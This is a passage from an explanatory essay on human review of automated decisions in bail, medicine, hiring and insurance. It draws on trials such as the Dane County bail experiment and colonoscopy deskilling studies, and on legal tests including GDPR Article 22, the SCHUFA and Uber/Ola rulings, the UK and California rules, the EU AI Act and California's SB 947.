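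In the MASAI trial, at least one radiologist examined every image, and the software's score determined which images a second radiologist also read. That differs from asking a doctor to approve a finished diagnosis. The trial is good evidence for this way of dividing the work, but it didn't measure how often radiologists rejected a wrong score.

### A randomised trial in a bail court

In Dane County, Wisconsin, a judge decides soon after an arrest whether to release someone on a signed promise to return or to require cash bail. A scoring tool called the Public Safety Assessment uses the person's age and criminal history to estimate the risk that they will miss court, commit a new crime or commit a violent one. A fixed set of rules then turns the scores into a recommendation. The tool is a simple formula, much older in design than today's language models.

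Kosuke Imai and his colleagues arranged for the judge to see this recommendation in a random half of cases. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, use the trial to compare the judge's decisions with and without the tool. They count a decision as an error if the judge released someone who then offended, or required bail from someone who would not have offended if released. Nobody can observe that second outcome. But random assignment makes the two groups of defendants alike on average, so the unknown total of people who would not have offended cancels out:

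change in error rate = change in share released who offend − change in share released who do not

Suppose that, for every 1,000 defendants, the recommendation led the judge to release ten fewer people who would have offended and ten fewer who would not. The change in the number of wrong decisions would be −10 − (−10) = 0, so the judge would have become stricter but no more accurate. The method assumes that the recommendation affects defendants only through the judge's decision. This assumption would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants about the recommendation and they behaved differently as a result.

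In the interim data, covering 1,891 cases, seeing the recommendation did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge agreed with the recommendation in 75.5% of cases after seeing it and would have agreed in 69.9% without seeing it. The share of defendants who had to post cash bail was 25.6% with the recommendation and 25.2% without. Ben-Michael and colleagues also found no sign that the judge overrode the tool mainly when it was wrong.

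The tool would have done worse alone than the judge did, mostly by requiring bail from more people who would not have offended. The researchers tried Llama 3, a language model from Meta, on the same information and found the same problem. How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of error is compared with the other. In the data on missed court dates, the judge clearly did better than the tool if unnecessary bail is considered at least 1.63 times as bad as releasing someone who then fails to appear. In the data on violent crime, the judge clearly did better even if unnecessary bail is considered only about a third as bad as releasing someone who then commits a violent crime. Many people would consider the violent crime much more than three times as bad as unnecessary bail, and for them the comparison is inconclusive.

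These are interim figures from a trial in one county. Cash bail also does not always lead to detention, because some people pay it and go home. But the small effect is not unusual. *Man and Machine* (2026), a review of research on courts, concludes that such tools have had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing decisions so far.

### The case that review lowers accuracy

The judge's independence helped because the tool was less accurate than the judge. When a system is more accurate than its reviewer, a disagreement between them is more likely to be the reviewer's mistake than the system's. This is the strongest argument against requiring human review everywhere.

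*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviews 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever was better alone. The losses were largest when people made decisions and when the AI was more accurate than people. When people were more accurate alone, adding AI usually helped.

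If review is free and every error is equally serious, review is worthwhile under the earlier formula when the reviewer corrects more errors than she adds. The table shows how many right decisions she can overturn before review stops being worthwhile, assuming she catches half the errors.

| System's accuracy | Share of right decisions she can overturn before accuracy falls |
|---|---|
| 80% | 12.5% |
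| 95% | 2.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |

If a software update makes a system more accurate, a reviewer who used to improve its decisions can start to make them worse, even if she works just as well as before. When the system is right 99% of the time, a reviewer who catches half its errors but overturns 1% of its correct decisions adds about twice as many errors as she fixes.

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American doctors written cases and let a random half use GPT-4, a leading language model at the time. Access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnoses, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors who used only conventional resources.

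Both findings are now partly out of date, because the models are older and people have learned to use them better. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes a later randomised trial in which GPT-4 modestly improved doctors' handling of patient care tasks, and other work suggesting larger benefits when doctors receive training. These gains show that doctors can learn to use AI, but they don't answer the argument against review, because that requires also comparing the doctors with the model working alone. The stronger the model, the harder it is for doctors using it to do better than the model alone.

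One reply is that people often have information that the system lacks. A nurse may notice that a patient is confused, and a manager may know that an employee spent two months training a colleague. The Dane County results support this reply but don't prove it. The judge did better than two systems that saw only a few facts about each defendant, but may simply have weighed those same facts better. The diagnosis experiments can't test the reply, because the doctor and the model were given the same facts in a written case. GPT-4's 16-point lead is therefore much stronger evidence about reasoning from a complete file than about diagnosing a patient in person.

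Another reply is that review has purposes other than accuracy. A person can explain a refusal, listen to an objection and take responsibility for the result. Experiments on accuracy can't support or refute this claim, because it concerns what people are owed, but they do show that having a reviewer isn't enough. A recruiter who has only copied a ranking has to invent any explanation she gives a rejected applicant.

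There is also some evidence that human involvement needn't reduce quality. Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, ran a field experiment with a large European savings bank, in which customers received investment advice either from AI alone or from AI with a banker who had the final say. The banker's involvement did not make the advice worse, and customers were more likely to follow it. This was mainly because a person's involvement made the advice more appealing, not because customers thought it was better. The effect helped them because the advice was sound, but it would also make them easier to mislead with bad advice.

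The experiments give the first reply some support, mainly in court, while the second remains a matter of principle. This is a reasonable case for requiring review where people know things that the file leaves out. Where the file contains everything relevant and the system is clearly more accurate, an organisation that still wants a person to decide should admit that this may lead to more errors.

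### What happened to detection after doctors used AI

People who always use AI to make decisions may become worse at making them without it. Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial operators in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). Automation leaves operators to take over in the most difficult situations but removes the daily practice that would prepare them.

The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer, and software can mark suspicious areas on the screen. In randomised trials, the software raised the share of examinations in which doctors found at least one adenoma by about eight percentage points.

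Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied how doctors performed without the software after it had been introduced. Four Polish centres introduced it in late 2021 and used it only on some days. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 unassisted ones from the three months after. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

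This was an observational study, so something other than AI could have caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, and the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age, sex and other factors and still found a decline, but they had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

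The assisted examinations give more reason for doubt, because their detection rate of 25.3% was also below the earlier 28.4%, though not significantly so. Lost skill could explain this, but so could any change in patients or workload that affected both kinds of examination. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous ones, did not fall. Three months is also a short time for someone with decades of experience to lose a skill. Doctors may instead have paid less attention on days without the software because they had grown used to its help, and that would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

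*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no such decline. The study followed one centre from 2021 to 2023, after it had installed the software in half of its examination rooms, and compared 4,712 patients with similar characteristics. Detection without the software held steady, and the doctors who had been best at the start improved. This study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but it covered a single centre, excluded examinations by novices and was not randomised by doctor. Neither study settles the question, though together they suggest that loss of skill is possible but not inevitable.

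### Why review is hard to restore

Lost skill is only one obstacle to bringing back human review. By the time an organisation discovers that the software makes serious errors, perhaps in the third year of use, it may no longer have the people or records to check every decision.

Junior staff usually learn by handling routine cases under supervision. If software takes over those cases, the organisation may not notice a shortage of skilled staff until its senior staff leave. A radiologist needs several years of specialist training, so a hospital that stops training them can't replace a retiring one with a beginner. The mammogram study adds to this concern, because wrong suggestions misled the least experienced readers most. A trainee who always sees the software's answer first may also never learn how well she would do without it.

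Staff cuts are a more immediate obstacle to restoring full human review. Suppose a company had eight recruiters reading every application and keeps two after buying a screening tool. If it later wants every application read again, each of the two would have to read four times as many as before. The company will be tempted to have them click through the list, which would look like review but provide little of the benefit. Hiring six more recruiters would take months and cancel much of the saving that justified the software.

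The organisation also needs to compare the software with decisions that people made without it. It has a record of such decisions from before it introduced the system. Afterwards, each score may influence the person who sees it, so agreement between the person and the software is weak evidence that either is right. New staff who have only worked with the software don't provide an independent comparison either.

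In the Polish figures, the detection rate with the software was about three percentage points higher than the unassisted rate in the same months, but about three points lower than the rate before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials may have overstated the software's benefit because the doctors in them had already worked with AI when they performed the unassisted examinations. A hospital can check whether its own comparison has this problem only if it recorded its detection rate before introducing the software.

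An organisation can keep this option open by having people decide a random share of cases without the software. If recruiters receive 5% of 10,000 applications a year without a score, they get 500 files to practise on, and the employer can keep comparing decisions made with and without the software. If the software improves accuracy, some applicants in that 5% will receive a less accurate decision. That is hard to justify for urgent scans, but much easier for decisions that someone can check again before they take effect.

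### Remedies that researchers have tested

Telling people to be careful has had disappointing results. The doctors in Pakistan had been trained in AI and still did worse with flawed advice. In the University of Washington experiment, some participants first took a test that measures unconscious associations between race and status. Wilson and colleagues report that this raised the selection of applicants who did not fit the stereotype by about 13%. But none of the comparisons between specific groups was statistically significant, so employers shouldn't rely on such a test to protect applicants.

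AI explanations don't consistently reduce automation bias either, and they sometimes increase trust in wrong advice, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A wrong diagnosis may be more persuasive with a plausible explanation than without one. Advice that asks people to reflect may work better in some situations. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) tested this with 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States, comparing it with ordinary AI advice and no advice. AI reduced some common errors of judgement, but the effect depended on the AI's design and the type of error. The scenarios were general, so the result is only a starting point for hiring or medicine.

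A more promising approach is for reviewers to record their own judgement before they see the AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two related designs, in which people had to wait for the advice or request it. The 199 online participants followed wrong advice less often with these designs than when they saw advice with an explanation. But they liked the most effective designs least, so staff who can choose their own workflow may pick a less effective one.

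In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) studied 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays with AI assistance. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether it was right or wrong. When they disagreed with it, they were also less likely to ask for a colleague's opinion. Recording an answer first may therefore make people more attached to it, which helps if they are more accurate than the AI but hurts if they are less accurate. The extra step did not make the task take longer.

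Even if accuracy stays the same, having reviewers record their judgements before they see the AI's gives the organisation independent judgements to compare with it. If a recruiter gives a file a high grade and then lowers it after seeing the software's score, the employer has evidence of the software's influence, which it would not have if it kept only the final grade.

In another design, the person and the AI decide separately, and a second person decides only the cases where they disagree. Suppose each decision is a yes or no, people are wrong 10% of the time, the AI is wrong 5% of the time, and their errors are independent. The first person and the AI agree on a wrong answer in 0.5% of cases and disagree in 14%. The second person gets a tenth of those disagreements wrong, which adds 1.4%. The total error rate is 1.9%, compared with 5% for the AI alone. Real gains will be smaller because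 people and the AI tend to get the same difficult cases wrong. The second person also has to judge the case without knowing which answer came from the AI, or automation bias could affect the final decision.

The Joint Research Centre experiment suggests putting more effort into the software, since the fair AI reduced a gender bias that the reviewers had not filtered out. The remaining bias by nationality shows that better software can't replace reviewers.

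Organisations can also test their own reviewers by planting known errors among real cases. In airport security, software adds images of weapons to X-rays of ordinary bags and records whether the screener reacts. Similarly, an employer could insert invented strong applicants with low scores and count how many the recruiters advance despite the score. It would also need to include applicants who deserve a low score, since otherwise a recruiter who advanced everyone would get full marks. The recruiters must not be able to tell which applicants are invented, and the employer has to remove those applicants before filling interview slots.

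## What makes a decision a human one

Decision ownership means that a named person has the authority, information and time to decide, gives the reasons and answers for the result. A recruiter who is good at spotting errors does not own the decision if they have no power to advance an applicant whom the software ranked low. Legal tests usually concern only whether a human was involved, so an organisation can sometimes pass them with a reviewer who meets few of the conditions for ownership.

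### Article 22 and the word "solely"

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main law on personal data. National Law Review explains that Article 22 prohibits fully automated decisions that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, with exceptions that include the person's consent and necessity for a contract. Even under those two exceptions, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of what Article 22 covers.

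Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Taken literally, one click by a recruiter would put a rejection outside the rule. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2018), which say that a token gesture is not enough. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

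Deployers have a good reason to claim that a person was involved. If a recruiter took a real part in a rejection, Article 22 doesn't apply, and the applicant can't use it to contest the result. An employer can therefore benefit from adding a reviewer to avoid the article's duties, and the cheapest reviewer is one who approves everything. A test of human involvement has to detect this kind of review, or employers will benefit from using it.

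### When a score is already the decision

The EU's highest court, the CJEU, ruled on credit scoring in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA. The agency argued that it had not made a decision, because the lender was free to ignore the score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan.

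The court was worried about a gap in protection. If the lender alone had made a decision, OQ would have had nobody to ask for an explanation. The lender might not know how SCHUFA calculated the score, and SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing. Treating the score as a decision gives the person a right against the organisation that knows how it was calculated.

The same reasoning could apply to a hiring score if an employer almost never interviews anyone who scores below a certain level. But SCHUFA calculated scores for its own business, while a provider of hiring software often handles data on the employer's instructions. In that case the employer, not the provider, would probably be responsible for the score.

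The CJEU set no percentage for "strongly". The German court that referred the case had said that a poor score led to refusal almost every time, but that isn't conclusive, because loan officers might have refused the same people without seeing the score. A lender can test this by having its officers judge a sample of applications without the score. If they refuse 60% of low scorers in that sample and 95% when they can see the score, the difference of 35 percentage points measures the score's influence much better than the 95% does. In the Wisconsin bail trial, the corresponding difference was under six points.

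### The Uber and Ola rulings

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered human reviewers more directly in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023. In one of them, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud, which cost the drivers a significant part of their income. Uber had no personal contact with them about the deactivations, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*. A lower court had accepted Uber's claim that its employees checked the software's findings, but the appeal court did not. Turner (2023), a barrister, quotes its finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The deactivations therefore counted as solely automated.

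The law firm BDK Advokati concludes that a reviewer must be authorised and competent to change the decision, much as the 2018 guidelines say. The lack of contact with the drivers is also a problem, because a driver whose route looks fraudulent may have taken a detour around an accident, and a reviewer who sees only the software's data can't discover this. So even a careful reviewer may need to hear from the person concerned before the evidence is complete.

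The drivers had asked Uber and Ola for information about the decisions. In Ola's case, they wanted to see the "fraud probability score" and "earning profile" it held on them, according to WageIndicator's summary of that ruling. The court treated calculating such scores as an automated decision, eight months before the CJEU did so in SCHUFA. It also ruled that Uber couldn't rely on trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining its decisions, according to the EU agency Eurofound.

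Three of the four deactivated drivers won this part of their case. In October 2023 a court in Amsterdam ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for withholding information it had been ordered to provide, plus €4,000 for each further day it did not comply, as the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Netherlands* (2023) reports. The penalty didn't establish whether the drivers had committed fraud.

EU law now goes further for platform work. The Platform Work Directive, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026, requires a human to take any decision to suspend or terminate a platform worker's account. Ponce Del Castillo (2026) warns in *How the Digital Omnibus Could Unravel Europe’s Digital Safeguards* that these rights also depend on the GDPR. If the EU narrows the GDPR's right to information, workers may find it harder to prove that no human took the decision.

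### What may change in Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on automated decisions and make such decisions easier. The member states have since resisted. In *The Digital Omnibus*, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomed an early draft of the member states' position because it no longer weakened Article 22, the GDPR's rule on automated decisions.

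*Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an April note from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, describes a later draft. The draft keeps the prohibition and its limited exceptions, but would relax one exception through a recital, a passage that guides how courts read the law. Under the recital, an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The Council's June note, *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), lists no changes to the prohibition, its exceptions or the recital.

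The recital could matter a lot in hiring. The 2018 guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to discard the irrelevant ones. Under the new wording, an employer with 200 applications could make a similar argument, even though a recruiter could read them all in a few days. Applicants could still ask for a human to intervene, but only after the rejection and only if they knew software had made the decision.

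None of this is law yet, and the present Article 22 applies until the EU adopts an amendment. The member states agreed their position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks begin once the European Parliament has agreed its own, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Rudl expects that to happen in February.

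### The British and Californian tests

The UK has already changed its version through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. The Act treats a decision as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. It doesn't list what a reviewer must do, but it requires anyone applying the test to consider, among other things, how far the decision was produced by profiling, which means using software to evaluate someone's characteristics, such as their performance at work. A recruiter who relies heavily on a score is therefore less likely to count as meaningfully involved, which resembles the reasoning in SCHUFA.

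The Act also reduces the consequences of failing the test. Organisations may generally make solely automated decisions if they inform the person, let them respond and give them access to human review. The old restrictions remain mainly for decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity. A minister can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

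The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decision-making technology apply from 1 January 2027 to significant decisions about employment, healthcare, housing, education and lending. They cover software that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't apply if a person knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it together with any other relevant information, and has the authority to make or change the decision.

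A recruiter who reads only the top 50 of 500 ranked applications may meet all three conditions for those 50. She has analysed nothing for the other 450, so the employer has arguably let the software reject them and must follow the rules. These require a notice before the software is used and an explanation on request. They also give people a right to opt out, but an employer can refuse this in hiring if the tool works as intended and doesn't unlawfully discriminate, or if applicants can appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

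### Oversight in the AI Act

Under the GDPR and in California, the rules on automation do not apply to a decision with enough human involvement. Article 14 of the AI Act instead requires providers of high-risk systems to make human oversight possible however the deployer uses the output. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the deployer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

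The AI Act doesn't generally specify when a person must review a system's output. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, trace Article 14 to earlier EU papers that accepted both approval before an output takes effect and review afterwards. An expert group had also suggested that more testing could make up for less supervision. Human oversight was thus always one of several controls, which may explain why Article 14 is so flexible.

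Its one strict rule concerns software that identifies people remotely, for example from their faces. A deployer can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, migration and border authorities are exempt where this requirement is considered disproportionate under the law, even though a wrong match there can lead to an arrest.

The duties for high-risk systems have moved to 2 December 2027 and, for some products, 2 August 2028, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. Employment falls under the earlier date. The amendment that changed the dates took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It also softened a separate duty on staff knowledge of AI, which providers and deployers must now support without having to guarantee a particular level, according to EACCNY, a transatlantic chamber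 of commerce. That change doesn't remove Article 26's competence requirement for overseers.

| Test | Question | What the reviewer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Did the decision rest solely on automated processing? | Authority and competence to change it; all relevant data |
| SCHUFA | Did the organisation draw strongly on the score? | Not specified |
| Uber and Ola | Was the review more than symbolic? | A real influence on the outcome |
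| UK Act | Was there meaningful human involvement? | Not specified, but heavy use of profiling counts against it |
| California's privacy rules | Did a person analyse the output and have power over the decision? | Ability to interpret the output; other relevant information; authority |
| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | Can people effectively oversee the system? | Understanding of its limits, awareness of automation bias, power to override or stop it |

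None of these tests sets a minimum time for review, and none requires the reviewer to form a view before seeing the software's answer.

### What a reviewer needs, and how to prove it

An organisation can write a policy that meets all the conditions above and still have reviewers who change nothing. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check oversight. An auditor can use a checklist, covering items such as whether reviewers have been trained and whether there is a stop button. This is cheap, but it can confirm compliance without showing that anyone catches errors. Researchers can also watch reviewers at work and measure how often they detect bad outputs and correctly override them. This gives direct evidence of whether reviewers catch errors, but it costs much more, and the result may not apply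 to another workplace or to the next version of the software.

Langer and colleagues suggest supplementing the checklist with experiments where it leaves doubt. Ordinary records can also provide much useful evidence, if the organisation keeps them.

The reviewer must first have the authority to change the outcome. A job description that lets her refuse a recommendation is weak evidence of that authority, and a record of what happened when she refused is better. If she overrode the software 40 times last year and her manager restored its answer in 35 of those cases, the authority lies with the manager or the software. A complete lack of overrides is also suspicious. If the software is wrong 1% of the time and reviewers catch half its errors, 5,000 decisions should produce about 25 overrides. Having none suggests that the software is nearly perfect or that nobody is reviewing it. A quota for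 overrides would be a poor response, because reviewers could meet it by changing decisions at random.

The reviewer also needs the underlying evidence. For a job application, that means the résumé and answers, not only the grade. For a dismissal, it includes the employee's own account. An access log can prove that a reviewer never opened a document, but not that she read one she opened. Summaries need particular care, because an AI system that overlooks a qualification when scoring a file may also leave it out of the summary.

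A competent reviewer knows both the work and the software's weaknesses. Training certificates show little about either. For example, doctors trained in AI still followed wrong advice. A reviewer's results on the planted cases described earlier, which have known answers, are much better evidence.

A reviewer's independent judgement is hard to observe. The best evidence is a provisional judgement that she recorded before seeing the software's answer, at least for a random sample of cases. If she learns something from the software and changes her view, she has still made the decision herself. But if she can't say what changed her mind, she probably deferred to the software.

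Finally, the reviewer should record her reasons when she decides. Reasons written after a complaint are less useful, because almost anyone can justify a decision once they know the outcome. Langer and colleagues make a similar point about audits, where an organisation can defend nearly any form of oversight afterwards as the best available. The reasons should also refer to facts in the file. To check this, an auditor could remove the names from 20 files and their 20 sets of reasons, then ask a colleague to match them. If the colleague can't, the reasons are too general to explain any particular decision. A perfect match proves little if an AI system wrote the reasons, so the organisation also needs to record who drafted them.

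### How much time review takes

Time is the easiest condition to check, because it needs only arithmetic. If an employer receives 10,000 applications and a recruiter spends six minutes on each:

10,000 × 6 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours = 25 forty-hour weeks

One recruiter would need about half a year to review all the applications, with no meetings, interviews or breaks. Five recruiters could finish in five weeks. Letting software advance applicants without review saves little time if most are refused. If 1,000 are advanced and 9,000 refused, reviewing only the refusals still takes 900 hours.

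Sorting the files by difficulty helps more. Suppose 4,000 applicants lack a licence that the job legally requires, and a recruiter can confirm this in one minute each. Those files take about 67 hours and the other 6,000 take 600 hours, so the total falls by a third. The employer should still check that the software reads licences correctly, since most of the quick rejections now depend on it.

An auditor can also work backward from staffing records to the average time available per file, without watching anyone. If two recruiters had two weeks for the 10,000 applications, they had 160 hours, or at most 58 seconds per file on average. The average doesn't show how they divided the time. They may have read 1,600 files carefully for six minutes each and opened none of the others.

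The best-known real figure is far lower, at an average of 1.2 seconds per refused claim, according to internal records from the American health insurer Cigna. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes the company's PxDx system, which compared the diagnosis on a claim with the tests or procedures Cigna accepted for it and flagged those that didn't match. A company doctor then signed off the refusals in batches. The records show that Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022.

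300,000 × 1.2 seconds = 360,000 seconds = 100 hours

300,000 × 6 minutes = 30,000 hours = 750 forty-hour weeks

At Cigna's rate, one person could get through the employer's 10,000 applications in three hours and twenty minutes. ProPublica also reported that one doctor refused about 60,000 claims in a month. Even if she had spent 160 hours on nothing else, she would have had less than ten seconds for each.

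Cigna called the reporting misleading and said that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, without AI, that it used to pay doctors faster for common, inexpensive procedures. It added that the review took place after treatment, so it didn't stop anyone from receiving care. The reply deserves serious consideration, because if a published policy excludes a test for a certain diagnosis, comparing two codes may need no medical judgement, and spending six minutes on it would be a waste. A refusal after treatment may still leave the patient to pay for it, though.

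But if comparing codes is enough, the doctor's signature adds nothing. Cigna could have described the refusals as automatic and named whoever approved the list of accepted codes. If the claim did need medical judgement, for example because the patient had an unusual condition that the code didn't show, 1.2 seconds was too short to exercise it. In either case, the doctor who signed did not make the individual decision.

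### Who answers for an approved error

When a person approves a wrong recommendation, their organisation is usually legally responsible. Under the GDPR, the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data must be able to show that it followed the rules, and may have to compensate people it harmed. An employer is generally liable when its recruiter discriminates, whether or not software suggested the choice. Professionals can also be held personally responsible. A doctor may lose her licence, and a court may penalise a lawyer who files a false citation.

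The provider's liability is less settled. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software placed on the market after 9 December 2026, but only for certain losses, such as injury and damaged property. A rejected applicant can't use it to recover lost salary. In the US, the Workday case may clarify when a provider is directly liable to applicants.

Who should take the blame inside the organisation is a separate question. A fair rule is that people answer for what they knew or should have known and had the power to change. Suppose a recruiter approves 400 rejections in an eight-hour day, at 72 seconds each, and one is wrong because the software misread a foreign degree. If her manager set that target, and she had warned that she couldn't read the files properly, most of the responsibility belongs to the manager. If she had only 30 files that day and ignored an obvious mistake, most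 of it belongs to her. In both cases, the executive who bought the software shares the responsibility if he knew that it misread foreign degrees.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the person nearest to a complex automated system can absorb the blame when something goes wrong, which protects the system's reputation and the company behind it. The title refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, an indicator light led operators to believe that a valve had closed, when it showed only that the control system had sent the signal to close it. Early accounts of the accident still put much of the blame on the operators.

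A later case fits her argument, though not perfectly. In 2018 a self-driving test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. Prosecutors didn't charge the company, but the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and had no adequate measures against the inattention that automation tends to cause. Vasquez was at fault, so she was not merely a scapegoat. But she was the only person convicted, even though Uber had more power to prevent this kind of accident.

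A recruiter or claims doctor could end up in the same position. Her review would then do more to explain errors away than to prevent them, because the organisation could blame her judgement for any wrong refusal with her name on it and leave the software and workload unchanged.

### The case against oversight duties, and a reply

Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) extends this criticism to the law. Green examined 41 policies on human oversight and found that they generally assume people can notice and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they do badly. If so, the policies provide little protection. They can also make a flawed tool seem acceptable. For example, an agency that would never let an unreliable system decide on its own whom to detain may use it once an official has to sign each detention, even if the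 official almost always agrees.

Green proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, then provide evidence that the proposed oversight works, and finally submit the plan to public review. This puts the burden of proof on agencies before anyone is harmed. The proposal is harder to apply to private employers, which have no comparable public process. Langer and colleagues' concerns about cost also apply, because a small firm can't run an experiment each time its software changes.

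Supporters of human decision-makers can reply that people can challenge a decision when a named person made it. An applicant can ask a recruiter why she rejected him, give her a document she missed, or call her as a witness, none of which he can do with a score. When the court wanted to know how Meta had selected employees for its layoffs, a personnel director gave an account under oath, which the plaintiffs could then try to contradict. If Meta had been able to say only that a system had ranked the employees, the plaintiffs would have had nobody to question about the choice of criteria.

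This is a good reason to require a named decision-maker, but it works only if that person knows something about the decision. A doctor who, with her colleagues, refused 300,000 claims at 1.2 seconds each could give her name and confirm that she had signed, but she could hardly explain why a particular patient's test was unnecessary. The patient would know whom to blame but would have very little reasoning to challenge.

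Elish and Green's objections are therefore strongest against duties that require a signature without giving the signer the conditions for owning the decision. An organisation could address much of their criticism by naming two people for each type of adverse decision: one to decide the case and give the reasons, and a senior manager to answer for the software, the workload and the reviewers' error rate. The applicant could then challenge the recruiter's judgement, and if he learned that she had had 58 seconds for his file, he would know which manager had allowed that.

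## Limits in hiring and performance evaluation

From 1 July 2027, California employers that discipline or dismiss someone mainly because of a software result must have a person confirm it. Governor Gavin Newsom signed this law, SB 947 (the No Robo Bosses Act), on 30 September 2026. Some accounts give an earlier starting date, such as 1 January 2027 in National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills*. The July date comes from the statute, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026).

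SB 947 protects employees but not job applicants, even though employers reject applicants far more often than they dismiss employees, and applicants are less likely to discover an error.

### What SB 947 requires

The statute covers software that uses machine learning, statistics, data analytics or AI to produce a simple output, such as a score or recommendation. The output must assist or replace human judgement and materially affect people. Attendance, productivity and customer-rating tools could qualify, according to National Law Review's *California's ‘No Robo Bosses Act’*. An employer's duties depend on how much it relies on the output.

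| Reliance on the output | Rule for disciplining or dismissing an employee |
|---|---|
| Solely | Prohibited |
| Primarily | A person must corroborate the decision; the employee gets a written notice and can request a description of their data |
| To a lesser extent | None of these duties |

The middle row covers many of the cases that Article 22 of the GDPR leaves out by using the word "solely". If a manager approves every dismissal with one click, her employer might fall outside the first row, but it would almost certainly still be relying primarily on the software, so someone would have to check the result.

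The reviewer can corroborate the output using the data behind it or other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer can't corroborate the output, or the reviewer concludes that it is inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss anyone. The employer can still dismiss the employee for a different reason, for example if the reviewer finds evidence of theft. The employer also doesn't have to delete the output, so a manager could still see it when rating the employee or considering her for promotion.

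The employer must send the notice when it tells the employee about the decision. The notice has to state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a person corroborated the output. It must also name a contact and explain that the employer may not retaliate. It doesn't have to include the output or the reasons for the decision.

The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of the data about her that the system used. She would learn almost nothing from a description as general as "attendance records", but one as specific as "absent on every working day in September and October" would let her reply that she was on leave. The statute sets no deadline for the employer's answer.

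Both the notice and the description come too late to prevent the dismissal. However, California's Labor Commissioner can order temporary relief to preserve the status quo during an investigation. This could help in a case like the Meta layoffs, where the court left employees to seek compensation later. An employee would have to complain quickly, because she may already have lost her job when the notice arrives.

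The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce SB 947, which carries a civil penalty of $500 per violation. National Law Review notes that the law gives employees no separate right to sue, though they may try to use another Californian statute that lets workers pursue labour-law penalties themselves.

### The gap left by "primarily"

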